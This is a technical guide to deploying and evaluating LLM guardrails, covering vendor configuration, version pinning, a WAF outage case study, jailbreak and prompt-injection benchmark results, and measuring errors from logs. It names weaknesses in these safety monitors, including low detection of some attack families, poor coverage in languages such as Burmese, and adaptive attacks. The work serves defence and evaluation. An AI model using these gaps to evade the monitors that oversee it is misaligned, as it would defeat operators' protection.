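According to Check Point's *AI Guardrails*, the company updates its own detectors daily to cover new attacks and reduce false alarms. Some updates begin with customers, who can submit misclassified messages in bulk. The October 22, 2025 entry in Lakera's *Changelog* (2025) records improvements to the prompt-attack and personal-data models "based on observed misclassifications". The entry gives no error rates, so customers have to check for themselves whether an update helped.

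Like Bedrock's content filters, a hosted policy has no setting for the detector's version. But Oracle announced in May that customers of its own hosted guardrails can name a version, such as 1.0.0, or omit it to get the default (*Pin a Guardrails Version in OCI Generative AI*, 2026).

Check Point customers who want a fixed detector can run the product themselves. Check Point's *Self-hosting AI Guardrails* lists stable, nightly and version-pinned releases of the container, which holds the software and its detectors. The sample command specifies "latest", so operators have to choose a pinned release themselves. An operator who copies the command unchanged could get a different detector the next time they set up a server.

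Self-hosting customers can keep their rules in JSON files and store them in Git. Check Point's *Configuring policies in Self-hosted AI Guardrails* makes customers responsible for the edit history and provides a tool to validate the files. The tool is worth running before every release because an invalid file crashes the container. *Projects* recommends the dashboard over policy files for self-hosted customers, but files make it easier to review a change and restore an old version.

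Many customers reach the service through a gateway with its own settings. Bifrost's *Lakera Guard* describes a gateway where the Lakera policy defines what counts as a violation, while the gateway's settings control when to check and whether to block, log or mask. Updating a gateway can therefore change the outcome even if the policy and detector stay the same. LiteLLM's "block" setting used to mask personal data when Lakera found nothing else wrong, but it now rejects the request. At the shop, a customer who typed an email address would have received an answer before the change and an error after it. LiteLLM users can restore the old behavior by choosing "mask". They can also ask Lakera for details of the build that handled each request, which makes detector changes easier to find in the logs.

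### Cloudflare's firewall at the network edge

Cloudflare runs a network that receives visitors' requests on behalf of websites. It has long sold a web application firewall (WAF), which blocks attacks on websites. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps* describes an addition for language models, formerly called Firewall for AI, that checks prompts for prompt injection, personal data and unsafe topics. Because the check happens before a request reaches the shop, the shop doesn't have to change its agent's code. But the firewall won't check a malicious delivery note that the agent fetches from the shop's own order system.

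Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* explains how the firewall gives each prompt a score from 1 to 99. Unlike OpenAI's moderation scores, a *low* score means that an attack is likely. The score does nothing until the customer writes a rule, such as this one:

`cf.llm.prompt.injection_score lt 20`

"lt" means "less than", so the rule matches prompts that score below 20. The customer separately chooses an action, such as logging the request, blocking it or issuing a challenge to test whether the visitor is a person. A challenge can discourage automated attacks, but a human attacker may pass it.

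Cloudflare suggests starting with a rule that logs prompts below about 40, reading the results and then switching to blocking. Suppose the shop receives these four messages, with invented scores:

| Message | Score | Below 20 | Below 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand that the agent reveal its hidden instructions | 6 | Match | Match |
| Question about whether a quoted scam email came from the shop | 27 | No match | Match |
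| Long complaint with an attack in the middle | 45 | No match | No match |
| Complaint about a broken kettle | 88 | No match | No match |

The log for the "below 40" rule would include the customer asking about a scam, so the shop could see that a limit of 40 is too strict and block below 20 instead. The log would not include the attack that scored 45. Cloudflare advises raising the limit if attacks are getting through, but the shop needs another way to find them, such as reading a random sample of unflagged messages.

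Rules can also combine signals. One of Cloudflare's examples blocks a prompt only if it scores below 30 for injection and the sender is probably a bot. This reduces false blocks but lets through attacks that people type themselves, so the shop might use it alongside a lower score limit that applies to all senders.

A blocking rule can return a custom message in a format the application can read. Cloudflare's example code includes a fallback message in case the reply is an ordinary web page, such as the standard Cloudflare block page. Without that fallback, a blocked customer might see a broken chat window.

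Cloudflare's page on prompt injection describes no setting for the version of the model that calculates the score. As with "omni-moderation-latest", a model update could therefore change what a rule blocks even if the rule stays the same.

### The rule that blocked nothing and stopped everything

On July 2, 2019, Cloudflare released a WAF rule that was set only to log, and it took down much of the company's service for 27 minutes. The rule had nothing to do with language models, but it was a rule update of the kind guardrail operators make all the time. It was meant to improve detection of cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious code in web pages. Graham-Cumming recounts the sequence in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (2019), with times in UTC:

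| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:31 | An engineer merges the approved change |
| 13:37 | The rule passes its automatic tests |
| 13:42 | Cloudflare releases it worldwide |
| 13:45 | The first alert goes out |
| 14:00 | Staff identify the WAF as the cause |
| 14:07 | They turn off the WAF everywhere |
| 14:09 | Traffic returns to normal |
| 14:52 | They turn the WAF back on with a fix |

The rule contained a regular expression, which describes a pattern of text. Part of it worked like `.*.*=.*`, which means "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything". Software that searches for such a pattern tries one way of dividing up the text and, if that fails, goes back and tries another. Matching "x=x" takes 23 steps, but with 20 x's after the equals sign it takes 555. Graham-Cumming's figures fit the formula *n*² + 7*n* + 15, where *n* is the number of x's after the equals sign, so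 a thousand x's would take about a million steps.

Cloudflare's "simulate" mode only logged what a rule would have blocked, but the servers still had to run the rule. Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks* (2019) points out that simulated rules ran on the same machines as enforced ones. When a new rule in simulate mode used up those machines' processors, visitors got error pages, and at one point Cloudflare had lost 80% of its traffic.

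The tests had checked whether the WAF blocked attacks and let through harmless requests, but not how much processor time it used. Engineers had also accidentally removed a protection against excessive processor use a few weeks earlier. A staged release could have kept these mistakes from causing a global outage. Cloudflare released its other software first to its own employees, then to a small group of non-paying customers, then to three test locations and finally to everyone. WAF rules skipped these stages so that Cloudflare could respond quickly to new attacks, and they typically reached every machine in under three seconds.

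This change was routine and did not need emergency speed. Cloudflare's remedy was to release ordinary rules in stages and keep the fast route for active attacks. Guardrail operators can do the same. A rule against an attack that is already obtaining fraudulent refunds may need to go everywhere at once, while a better definition of medical advice can wait a few days.

In log-only mode, a rule's wrong decisions don't affect customers, but its use of resources can. Suppose the shop runs a candidate language-model check in this mode on the same servers as the active check. A slow candidate can delay the active check or make it time out, and then the application either refuses customers or lets messages through unchecked. The shop can avoid this by running the candidate on separate servers and having the application wait only for the active check's answer.

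How much traffic a stage needs depends on the fault it is meant to catch. With 1,000,000 messages a month, 1% of the shop's traffic is about 330 messages a day. At that volume, a rule that takes 30 seconds per message would stand out within minutes. A rise in the false-block rate from 1% to 3% would mean about 10 false blocks a day instead of 3, and the shop might not notice for some time. It could use a small first stage to find crashes and delays, then a longer or larger one to find bad decisions.

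The off switch needs testing too. Cloudflare's staff had trouble reaching their own control panel because the login service ran on the network that had failed. If the shop's staff can turn off a broken guardrail only by asking an assistant or opening a page behind the same gateway, they could have the same trouble.

### NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit the operator runs

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is open-source software that operators run and configure themselves. It offers the five kinds of rail described earlier. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, the toolkit first works out a message's "canonical form", a short standard description of what the user wants, and then runs the dialog rails, which steer the conversation.

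The rule set is a folder of text files. NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails* shows a file called config.yml, which names the models and lists the active checks. Files ending in .co describe what each check does in a language called Colang, and actions.py holds any custom Python code. A small version for the shop might begin with this part of config.yml:

```yaml
rails:
  input:
    flows:
      - mask sensitive data on input
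      - check medical advice
```

The first check comes with the toolkit. The shop defines the second in a Colang file, here in Colang 1.0:

```
define bot refuse medical advice
  "I can't give medical advice. Please ask a doctor."

define subflow check medical advice
  $medical = execute is_medical_advice(text=$user_message)
  if $medical
    bot refuse medical advice
    stop
```

When a message arrives, the toolkit masks the chosen types of personal data and then runs this flow. The flow calls is_medical_advice, a Python function that the shop has to write and that can use any kind of detector. If the function returns true, the agent sends the refusal and the flow stops before the message reaches the main model.

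The order matters because the first check changes the text that the second one reads. The toolkit can run checks in parallel to save time, but NVIDIA warns that this can produce errors when a check modifies the input, so the shop should run these two in sequence.

Copied examples need as much care here as in agent frameworks. NVIDIA's sample config.yml lists a check called "activefence moderation on input" among the output checks. Judging by its name, that check would read the customer's message again instead of the agent's answer.

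Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes an endpoint in the company's version of the toolkit that runs the checks on a message, retrieved document or tool result without generating a reply. Operators can use it to test a configuration without paying for full answers. The shop could send its saved test messages to the old and new configurations and read every case where the results differ.

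Operators can keep the folder in Git, as they can with rules written in agent code, but they also have to pin the toolkit's release and any models that the checks call. If is_medical_advice uses a hosted model, the provider can still change the shop's decisions by changing the model.

### Models that read the policy with each request

Operators can avoid this dependence by downloading a guard model and running it themselves. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in two sizes, is one such model and works from a written policy. The shop could start with: "Block requests to diagnose an illness or recommend a treatment." After the mistake about flying with a chest infection, it could add: "Also block questions about whether someone is well enough to fly. Allow questions about what travel insurance covers."

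The new policy takes effect with the next request that includes it. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same until the operator replaces them, so if decisions change after an edit, the operator can rule out a silent update by the vendor. The operator should still record the model's runtime settings, such as how much it may reason before answering, since these can also affect the verdict.

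Editing one sentence can still affect decisions on other subjects, because the model reads the whole policy each time. In OpenAI's own test, the larger model often made at least one mistake when it applied several policies at once. That is a good reason to rerun all the old test cases, not only those about flying.

OpenGuardrails (Wang and Li, 2025), an open platform, also receives its rules with each request, but as a choice of categories and a threshold instead of free text. The same model could check for fraudulent advice at a bank and run without the political-content filter on a creative-writing site.

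The model's first word is either "safe" or "unsafe". Before choosing, it gives each word a raw score, *z*, and the platform converts the two scores into a probability:

p(unsafe) = exp(*z*unsafe) / (exp(*z*safe) + exp(*z*unsafe))

If the raw scores are 1.0 for "unsafe" and 0.5 for "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is about 0.62. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the text, but 0.7 would not.

Wang and Li also name the thresholds, but the names are easy to misread. They explain that high sensitivity should flag less certain cases, but their example assigns 0.3 to "low" and 0.7 to "high", so the "high" threshold flags the fewest cases. Setting the number directly avoids the confusion.

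The caller sends the settings, so the shop needs to log the categories and threshold for every decision, along with the model file used. Wang and Li compressed their model to make it run faster, and it kept more than 98% of its benchmark accuracy. Even a small loss in accuracy can change decisions on borderline messages, so a threshold chosen for one copy may not suit the other.

### Who can edit, pin and restore what

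Guardrails AI, another open-source framework, offers a "Hub" of validators, each of which checks for one kind of risk. Developers combine these validators into checks on inputs and outputs. PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, lists many validators separately, so a developer who pins the framework's version but not the validators' versions may get different checks after reinstalling the application.

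| Product | Who edits the rules | What the operator can pin | How to restore old rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point, hosted | The customer's administrators | The policy, by leaving it unedited; not the detectors | Assign the project to the old policy |
| Check Point, self-hosted with policy files | Whoever controls the files | The files and the container with its detectors | Put the old files back |
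| Cloudflare | The customer | The rule and its threshold; no setting for the scoring model | Enter the old rule again |
| NeMo Guardrails | Whoever controls the configuration folder | The folder, the toolkit and any models the operator hosts | Deploy the old commit |
| Guardrails AI | The application's developers | The framework and each validator package | Reinstall the old packages and code |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Whoever controls the policy text | The policy and the model's weights | Send the old policy |
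| OpenGuardrails | Whoever controls the request settings | The settings and the model's weights | Send the old settings |

The products that let operators pin the most also leave them the most work, including security fixes. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* describes a flaw in Guardrails AI, up to release 0.6.7, that let anyone who could publish a malicious validator run code on the computers of people who installed it. A team that pinned 0.6.7 to keep the guardrail's decisions stable would also have kept the flaw.

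### When the maintainer changes

The developers of an open-source toolkit may stop improving it. In September 2026, Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, announced that it had bought Guardrails AI and that the team would immediately begin work on Harvey's own projects (Harvey, 2026). Developers were downloading the Guardrails AI framework more than 250,000 times a month, but Harvey didn't say in the announcement who would maintain it.

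LLM Guard, a free set of checks from the security company Protect AI, is no longer maintained. Agent Security Index's product directory, *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, reports that the owners archived the project on July 9, 2026. Cankurt notes in *LLM Guard* that the last release dates from May 2025. The models that LLM Guard uses no longer have a maintainer either. Protect AI has announced that Palo Alto Networks, a much larger security company, completed its purchase of the business, but this may not be why the project was abandoned.

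A company that pinned that last release can keep using it, and the detectors' decisions should stay the same. But nobody is retraining the detectors on new attacks or on the messages they wrongly block, so the company has to retrain them itself or switch to another product, which would mean choosing new thresholds. A saved set of labelled messages from its own traffic would make either option much easier.

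## Independent and vendor-run comparisons of guardrails

Operators who have to replace a guardrail, as users of LLM Guard now do, can find several published rankings, some from companies that sell one of the ranked products.

The broadest recent comparison is *BELLS-O*, by Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), who don't sell guardrails. It tested 33 systems from 17 developers. Some were specialized guardrails, trained to detect harmful text or attacks. Others were general models such as GPT-5.2, given a short instruction to answer 1 for harmful text and 0 otherwise. *BELLS-O* left out filters that providers run only around their own models, such as Anthropic's classifiers, because customers can't put those in front of another model.

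### What BELLS-O measured

The four measures are detection rate, false-block rate, latency (the time per check) and cost. The authors built four of the eight test datasets and took the other four from public sources.

| Task | Dataset | Violating items | Legitimate items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Content moderation, input | 1,100 | 300 |
| Harmful answers | Content moderation, output | 1,000 | 300 |
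| Jailbreaks | In-house set | 5,507 | 899 |
| Jailbreaks | BET | 8,233 | 836 |
| Jailbreaks | WildJailbreak | 2,000 | 210 |
| Jailbreaks | In-the-Wild | 1,364 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | deepset | 263 | 399 |
| Prompt injection | Malignant | 199 | 1,367 |

The jailbreak sets contain less information than their sizes suggest. All 8,233 attacks in the BET set are variations on ten harmful requests, and its 836 legitimate items all contain the same harmless sentence. The authors estimate that, because of this overlap, the attacks provide about as much information as 155 unrelated ones.

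Waibl and colleagues give a 95% interval for each main rate, showing how much the rate could have varied by chance with the choice of test items. They ran the harmful-content tests five times and the jailbreak and injection tests once.

### Harmful content: similar detection, different speed

These are the results for ten of the 24 systems tested on harmful requests. The cost is for 1,000 requests, checked one at a time.

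| System | Detection rate | False-block rate | Cost | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict mode | 94.9% (93.4–96.1) | 0.0% (0.0–1.3) | $0.13 | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b (general) | 93.5% (91.9–94.9) | 0.3% (0.1–1.9) | $0.06 | 0.72 |
| Ministral 3B (general) | 92.9% (91.2–94.3) | 1.7% (0.7–3.8) | $0.03 | 0.43 |
| Lakera Guard, default policy | 89.6% (87.7–91.3) | 20.3% (16.2–25.2) | Free tier | 0.21 |
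| GPT-5.2 (general) | 89.5% (87.6–91.2) | 0.3% (0.1–1.9) | $0.49 | 1.04 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% (87.0–90.7) | 0.0% (0.0–1.3) | $0.08 | 0.51 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 74.1% (71.4–76.6) | 2.3% (1.1–4.7) | Free | 0.34 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% (67.6–73.0) | 2.0% (0.9–4.3) | $0.05 | 0.29 |
| Azure AI Content Safety, text analysis | 52.9% (50.0–55.8) | 1.7% (0.7–3.8) | Not given | Not timed |
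| ShieldGemma-2B | 18.3% (16.1–20.7) | 0.0% (0.0–1.3) | $0.02 | 0.03 |

The best specialized guardrails and the best general models detect about the same share of harmful requests. Qwen3Guard leads gpt-oss-120b by 1.4 percentage points, which could be chance. The five leading systems for harmful answers, two specialized and three general, also had similar detection rates, between 94.3% and 96.1%. In 2025, by contrast, general models outperformed commercial guardrails on an earlier version of the benchmark.

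Specialized guardrails were about five times faster than general models, comparing the median of each group. Part of that gap arose because many of the specialized guardrails were self-hosted, so their times include no network delay, while the general models were accessed over the internet. Among systems accessed over the internet, the specialized ones were about three times faster.

Qwen3Guard's false-block rate of 0.0% comes from only 300 legitimate requests, and a guardrail that wrongly blocks 1.3% of such requests could plausibly pass all 300 too. At the shop, a 1.3% rate would mean almost 13,000 wrongly blocked requests a month. The test requests were also clearly harmless, whereas the shop's customers sometimes write angry messages about burns and broken glass.

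The overall detection rate also hides large differences between the test's 11 equally weighted categories of harm. OpenAI's endpoint caught 95% of requests about physical harm but only 38% of those about scams, phishing and other manipulation. Azure's text analysis caught 93% of sexual content and 7% of requests about hacking, which suggests that it covers fewer subjects than the benchmark. For a shop worried about fraud, the relevant results are those for manipulation, where Qwen3Guard caught 93% and gpt-oss-120b about 96%.

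### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The 19 systems in the jailbreak test included five dedicated attack detectors. On three of the four datasets, the median general model caught more jailbreaks than the median dedicated detector. On the fourth, In-the-Wild, the median dedicated detector caught about 92% of jailbreaks and the median general model 73%. That dataset has no legitimate items, so a detector that flags almost everything does well on it.

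| System | Jailbreaks detected | Legitimate items flagged | Cost per 1,000 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard, default policy | 95.3% (94.9–95.7) | 81.9% (80.5–83.4) | Free tier | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.2 (general) | 90.5% (89.2–91.9) | 15.9% (13.6–18.2) | $1.05 | 1.25 |
| gpt-oss-120b (general) | 88.2% (86.4–90.0) | 14.7% (12.5–16.9) | $0.14 | 2.46 |
| GPT-5-mini (general) | 81.5% (80.1–83.0) | 7.6% (5.8–9.4) | $0.11 | 0.95 |
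| PIGuard | 72.7% (71.6–73.8) | 58.5% (56.0–61.1) | $0.07 | 0.21 |

The false-block rates depend on which requests count as legitimate. Waibl and colleagues include many harmless requests written in the form of a jailbreak, because answering them would hurt nobody. Dedicated detectors look for that form, so they flagged a median of 50.4% of these requests, compared with 14.2% for general models. An operator who wants to stop every attempted jailbreak, whatever it asks for, would call many of those flags correct.

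Few ordinary customers write messages like these, so Lakera Guard's 20.3% on everyday requests is a better guide than the 81.9% to how often it would block the shop's customers. That rate is still far too high for a shop.

A newer or larger general model mostly reduces false alarms. In five of six comparisons within a model family, the newer or larger model flagged fewer legitimate items, but in three of those five it also caught fewer jailbreaks. For example, GPT-5.2 flagged 15.9% of legitimate items and caught 90.5% of jailbreaks, while GPT-5.4 flagged 12.5% and caught 86.4%.

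Guardrails with good average scores can still miss some kinds of attack. For one attack family, the median detection rate across all 19 systems was 11.6%. Fixed test sets also overstate protection against adaptive attackers, who keep changing their prompts until one gets through.

Two dedicated detectors caught the most prompt injections. Lakera Guard caught 95.6% (93.8–97.3) but also flagged 14.4% (12.4–16.4) of legitimate items. PIGuard caught 92.1% (89.8–94.3) and flagged 0.3% (0.1–0.5) of legitimate items. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 69.2% (65.8–72.6).

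Most of that lead comes from the deepset dataset, where GPT-5.2 caught 36.5% and PIGuard 85.2%. On Malignant, they were close, at 96% and 99%. Many injections in deepset ask for nothing very harmful, but the general models had been told to look for harm, so a correct answer of "not harmful" was scored as a miss. An instruction to look for injected commands might have narrowed the gap, but the comparison didn't include one.

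PIGuard could suit the shop's delivery notes and product reviews, but Waibl and colleagues tested detectors on text alone, without tool calls, so their test doesn't show how well it would protect an agent.

### Choosing from a Pareto frontier

No system is best on all four measures, so Waibl and colleagues look for the Pareto frontier. A system is on the frontier if no other system is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. In the table for harmful requests, GPT-5.2 is off the frontier because Qwen3Guard detects more, blocks fewer legitimate requests, answers faster and costs less. Ministral 3B is on the frontier because every system that detects more also costs more.

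The frontier only rules out poor choices, so the operator still has to decide which measures matter. ShieldGemma-2B, for example, is on the frontier because nothing else is as fast, although it misses more than 80% of harmful requests.

Suppose the shop wants to check every customer message for harmful content before the agent replies. Speed and a low false-block rate matter most, because customers wait for each check and most of them have done nothing wrong. Qwen3Guard is the best choice in the table for this use.

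Qwen3Guard would cost more to run than the table suggests. Checking a million messages a month would keep the server busy for about 53 hours, which costs about $126 at the paper's price of $2.39 an hour, but keeping the server ready all month costs about $1,745. Using gpt-oss-120b through an online service would cost about $64 for the same messages, though each check would take half a second longer. At these prices, running Qwen3Guard becomes cheaper only above about 27 million messages a month, provided the server checks many at once.

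Now suppose the shop also wants to search each day's conversations for jailbreaks overnight, so that staff can learn from them. Nobody is waiting, and a false flag costs a minute of reading rather than a lost customer. If 1,000 suspicious messages include 200 real attacks, the rates above imply these results:

| System | Attacks found | False flags | Cost per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 181 | 127 | $1,049 |
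| gpt-oss-120b | 176 | 118 | $136 |
| GPT-5-mini | 163 | 61 | $105 |

Here gpt-oss-120b looks best. It finds almost as many attacks as GPT-5.2 for about an eighth of the price, and its 2.46 seconds per check don't matter at night. The shop could also download the model and pin its version. If the check had to block messages during the day, GPT-5-mini would be the best of the three, because each false flag would then block a customer.

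### Vendors that test their own products

In April 2026, Beijing Caizhi Tech published *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which the company's own product, DKnownAI Guard, came first. The team drew 1,018 entries at random from eight public datasets of attacks and harmful requests. The datasets label every entry as harmful, but the team reviewed each one and decided that a guardrail should block 852 and allow 166.

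The paper gives no intervals. Those below use the same formula as the intervals for harmful content above.

| Product | Detection rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 96.5% (95.0–97.5) | 9.6% (6.0–15.1) |
| Lakera Guard | 95.3% (93.7–96.5) | 12.7% (8.4–18.6) |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 87.2% (84.8–89.3) | 10.2% (6.5–15.8) |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 83.9% (81.3–86.2) | 14.5% (9.9–20.6) |

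DKnownAI ranked first on legitimate entries by a single entry, allowing 150 of 166 while AWS allowed 149. In detection, it led Lakera by ten entries out of 852. The detection gap between these two products and the other two is much larger and unlikely to be due to chance.

The team also chose a different blocking rule for each product. It counted an entry as blocked by Azure if the text analysis gave any severity above zero, the strictest setting. For Lakera, it counted only matches at the two highest confidence levels. Lakera missed 40 attacks. If weaker matches had caught 11 of them, Lakera would have had the highest detection rate, though probably with more false blocks.

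The company's own staff also decided the correct answers, which is a subtler problem. People who build a guardrail have a view of what counts as harmful, and their product probably reflects it. Even honest reviewers would therefore give it an advantage over competitors that define harm differently. The 166 legitimate entries are also borderline cases from attack datasets, so the false-block rate of about 10% is a poor measure of how often ordinary customers would be blocked, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

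The AI Guardrails Index of 2025 comes from Guardrails AI, the company behind the open-source framework. It covers 24 systems in six categories, including jailbreaks, personal data and off-topic requests. Waibl and colleagues credit it as one of the few earlier comparisons to report latency, but point out that the company's own products top most categories. The results may still be right, since a company may well build good detectors for the problems it chooses to measure, but buyers have reason to look for an independent test.

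Waibl and colleagues also criticize CircleGuardBench, another public benchmark, for combining accuracy, speed and resistance to attacks in one score. The shop's live chat and its overnight search need different systems, and a single score can't show which system suits each.

### How settings and data change a ranking

Lakera Guard appears in both comparisons, and its false-block rate ranges from 12.7% to 81.9%.

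| Test | Legitimate items | Detection rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waibl and colleagues, harmful requests | Everyday requests | 89.6% | 20.3% |
| Waibl and colleagues, jailbreaks | Mostly harmless requests in the form of a jailbreak | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Waibl and colleagues, prompt injection | Legitimate entries in two public datasets | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Borderline entries from attack datasets | 95.3% | 12.7% |

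The setting probably explains part of this. Waibl and colleagues used Lakera's default policy, which runs at the strictest level, L4, while Li and colleagues counted only matches at L1 and L2. A customer using L2 would learn more about false blocks from the vendor-run test, despite its other weaknesses.

Llama Guard 4's false-positive rate varies just as widely. It flagged 43% of harmless prompts in Slater's test but only 2.0% of the harmless prompts in the BELLS-O test on harmful requests.

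Qwen3Guard labels each text as safe, unsafe or controversial. It ranks first of 24 in strict mode, which counts controversial texts as harmful. In loose mode, its detection rate on harmful requests would fall from 94.9% to 82.3%, and it would rank seventeenth.

The wording of the instruction also matters for general models. Waibl and colleagues tried a short instruction and a longer, policy-style one. The longer one reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 93.9% to 86.1% but raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 74.5% to 84.5%. The published ranking uses the short instruction for every model, which treats the models equally but understates the accuracy an operator could get from Claude by testing both instructions.

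Scoring rules can also affect the results. Anthropic's own classifiers sometimes stopped a test prompt before Claude could judge it, and Waibl and colleagues counted each stop as a block. If they had excluded those prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-block rate in the jailbreak test would have been 3.5% instead of 14.4%. They did exclude prompts for which a model gave no usable verdict. The smaller gpt-oss-20b gave none for about a fifth of the prompts in the harmful-request test, so its published rates cover only the remaining prompts. In a live system, the operator would have to decide whether to allow or block messages that received no usable verdict.

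Test data can favor a system by accident. In an early run, a small Mistral model won by a wide margin, with a detection rate of about 97%. The researchers doubted the result because they had used another Mistral model to write some of the harmful requests. After they had a different model rephrase those requests, the rate fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much. They believe the small model had been detecting the other Mistral model's writing style.

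Results also go out of date. Waibl and colleagues compared their figures with a run about six months earlier. Over that time, Lakera Guard's detection of harmful answers rose by 7.8 points, and its false-block rate on everyday requests rose from 16.0% to 20.3%. They think a vendor update is the most likely cause. GPT-5.2's detection of harmful requests fell by 4.3 points, even though they called a dated version of the model. They couldn't find the reason, but concluded that pinning a model name doesn't keep everything the provider runs behind it the same.

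### Different scales and other languages

The products don't report their findings on a common scale, which makes it hard to set them equally strictly. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, faced this problem when they tested guardrails on 13,830 prompts and 7,810 answers in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. They converted every product's result to a number from 0 to 1:

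| Product | What it returned | Converted values |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Any number from 0 to 1 | Unchanged |
| Azure AI Content Safety | A whole number from 0 to 7 | 0, 0.143, 0.286 and so on to 1 |
| Google Model Armor | A whole number from 0 to 3 | 0, 0.33, 0.66, 1 |
| Lakera Guard | One of five levels | 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 1 |

The converted numbers aren't comparable across products. At a threshold of 0.5, Azure would start blocking at level 4 of 7, Model Armor at level 2 of 3 and Lakera Guard at the middle of its five levels. Azure's levels also measure severity, while the other two products' levels measure confidence.

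Tasawong and colleagues avoided choosing a threshold by using AUPRC, which summarizes a detector's precision as the threshold falls and the detector catches more harmful items. A perfect detector scores 100, and random guessing scores roughly the percentage of harmful items, which is 58 in their general set of 600 prompts. People edited machine translations of those prompts, so the set has the same prompts in every language.

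| Product | English | Average of seven Southeast Asian languages | Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 88.0 | 78.3 | 58.3 |
| Lakera Guard | 82.4 | 72.6 | 74.5 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 80.0 | 74.5 | 69.3 |
| Google Model Armor | 79.1 | 72.5 | 65.2 |

OpenAI's endpoint did best of the four in English but no better than guessing in Burmese, where it correctly flagged none of the 349 harmful prompts. The open models' scores fell less on average outside English. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, for example, scored 94.1 in English and 90.6 in the other languages. These results date from December 2025, and Google, for one, has released new detectors since.

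ShieldGemma-2B, which came last in the test on harmful requests with a detection rate of 18.3%, scored 83.1 on this measure in English, slightly above Lakera, Azure and Model Armor. It seems to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones fairly well, but the usual threshold of 0.5 is too high for it. Tasawong and colleagues found the same problem in two larger guard models, which did best at a threshold of about 0.1.

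A threshold that works in one language may not work in another. On the 251 harmless prompts in the general set, Lakera Guard wrongly flagged 8 in Thai and 58 in Vietnamese. A shop that set its threshold using Thai messages would have had about seven times as many false blocks in Vietnam.

Prompts about local customs are harder still. One part of the benchmark asks for content that breaks a country's norms or taboos, such as advice on how to violate the traditions of alms-giving in Myanmar. Model Armor scored 40.1 on the English versions, about half its score on the general set. Part of that drop reflects the smaller share of harmful prompts. Only about 22% of these prompts count as harmful, so guessing would score about 22, compared with 58 on the general set. The labels are also less certain, because annotators often disagreed and the authors marked many prompts as "sensitive", then counted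 those as safe.

Operators who give a model a written policy might also tell it to consider local norms. In the Southeast Asian languages, this instruction raised the score of a model trained on text from the region by 7.3 points, but lowered GPT-4o's by 1.5 and Llama 3.3's by 2.7. It seems to help only if the model already knows the norms, so operators should test it in each language before adding it to the rule set.

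## Measuring a live guardrail's errors from its logs

To find out how often a guardrail wrongly blocks their customers, operators need logs of live traffic and people to read some of them. Published tests can help operators choose a guardrail, but they can't measure this rate.

In the running example, the shop's guardrail makes 10,450 mistakes a month: 9,950 false blocks and 500 misses. A real shop would see only that the guardrail had blocked 14,450 requests and allowed 985,550. It would have to estimate the mistakes by reviewing samples.

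### What a log entry should hold

Suppose a customer asks whether travel insurance covers asthma, and the guardrail wrongly blocks the question. A useful log entry might look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Value | What it helps explain |
|---|---|---|
| Request ID and time | r-48213, December 3, 14:02 | Which conversation this belongs to |
| Decision | Blocked at user input | What the guardrail did, and where |
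| Score and threshold | 0.62, threshold 0.50 | How close the decision was |
| Rule matched | Medical advice | Which rule to correct |
| Rule-set version | 3 | Whether an edit caused the block |
| Detector version | 2026-10-15 | Whether a vendor update caused it |
| Status and latency | Completed in 210 ms | Whether the check ran, and how long the customer waited |
| Outcome | Customer phoned support; reviewer says the block was wrong | Whether the decision was correct |

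The outcome has to be added later, and most entries will never have one. The shop also needs to log the requests it allowed, so that it can look for any that the guardrail should have blocked.

Another useful field is each request's probability of being chosen for review. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest system that passes some images automatically and sends the rest to human reviewers. Passed images get a label mainly when an audit picks them, so the system records whether each label came from ordinary review or an audit, and how likely the audit was to pick that image. Pinterest needs those probabilities to combine the two groups of labels into a fair estimate.

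Commercial logs cover only part of this list. Cloudflare's *Firewall Events* includes the action, the rule's ID, the injection score and the request ID, but not the version of the model that calculated the score. In some products, operators can attach their own label to a rule, such as "injection-v4", which would at least identify the rule's version.

When logging is on, Google's Model Armor saves prompts, responses and results, according to Google Cloud's *Configure logging*. The application can send its own ID with each call so that the operator can match the check on a customer's question with the check on the agent's answer.

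### Why a block rate is not an error rate

Bedrock counts how often a guardrail intervenes and can split the count by guardrail version or type of policy, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics*. These counts help an operator notice a sudden change but don't show its cause.

Suppose the shop's block rate doubles from 1.4% to 2.8%. A wave of attacks could cause this by raising the share of violating requests from 0.5% to 2%, with the guardrail working exactly as before. A bad edit could produce the same graph by raising the false-block rate from 1% to about 2.35%, which would mean roughly 13,400 extra false blocks a month.

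Error counts can mislead too. When a customer sends too many requests, AWS rejects some of them, and Bedrock's metrics count these separately from invocations and errors. If the shop's code lets a message through when its check is rejected this way, unchecked messages could reach the agent while the error graph stays at zero.

Some operators run a second detector and count how often it disagrees with the first. A disagreement shows that one of the two is wrong, but not which one. If both detectors have the same blind spot, the count leaves out what they both miss.

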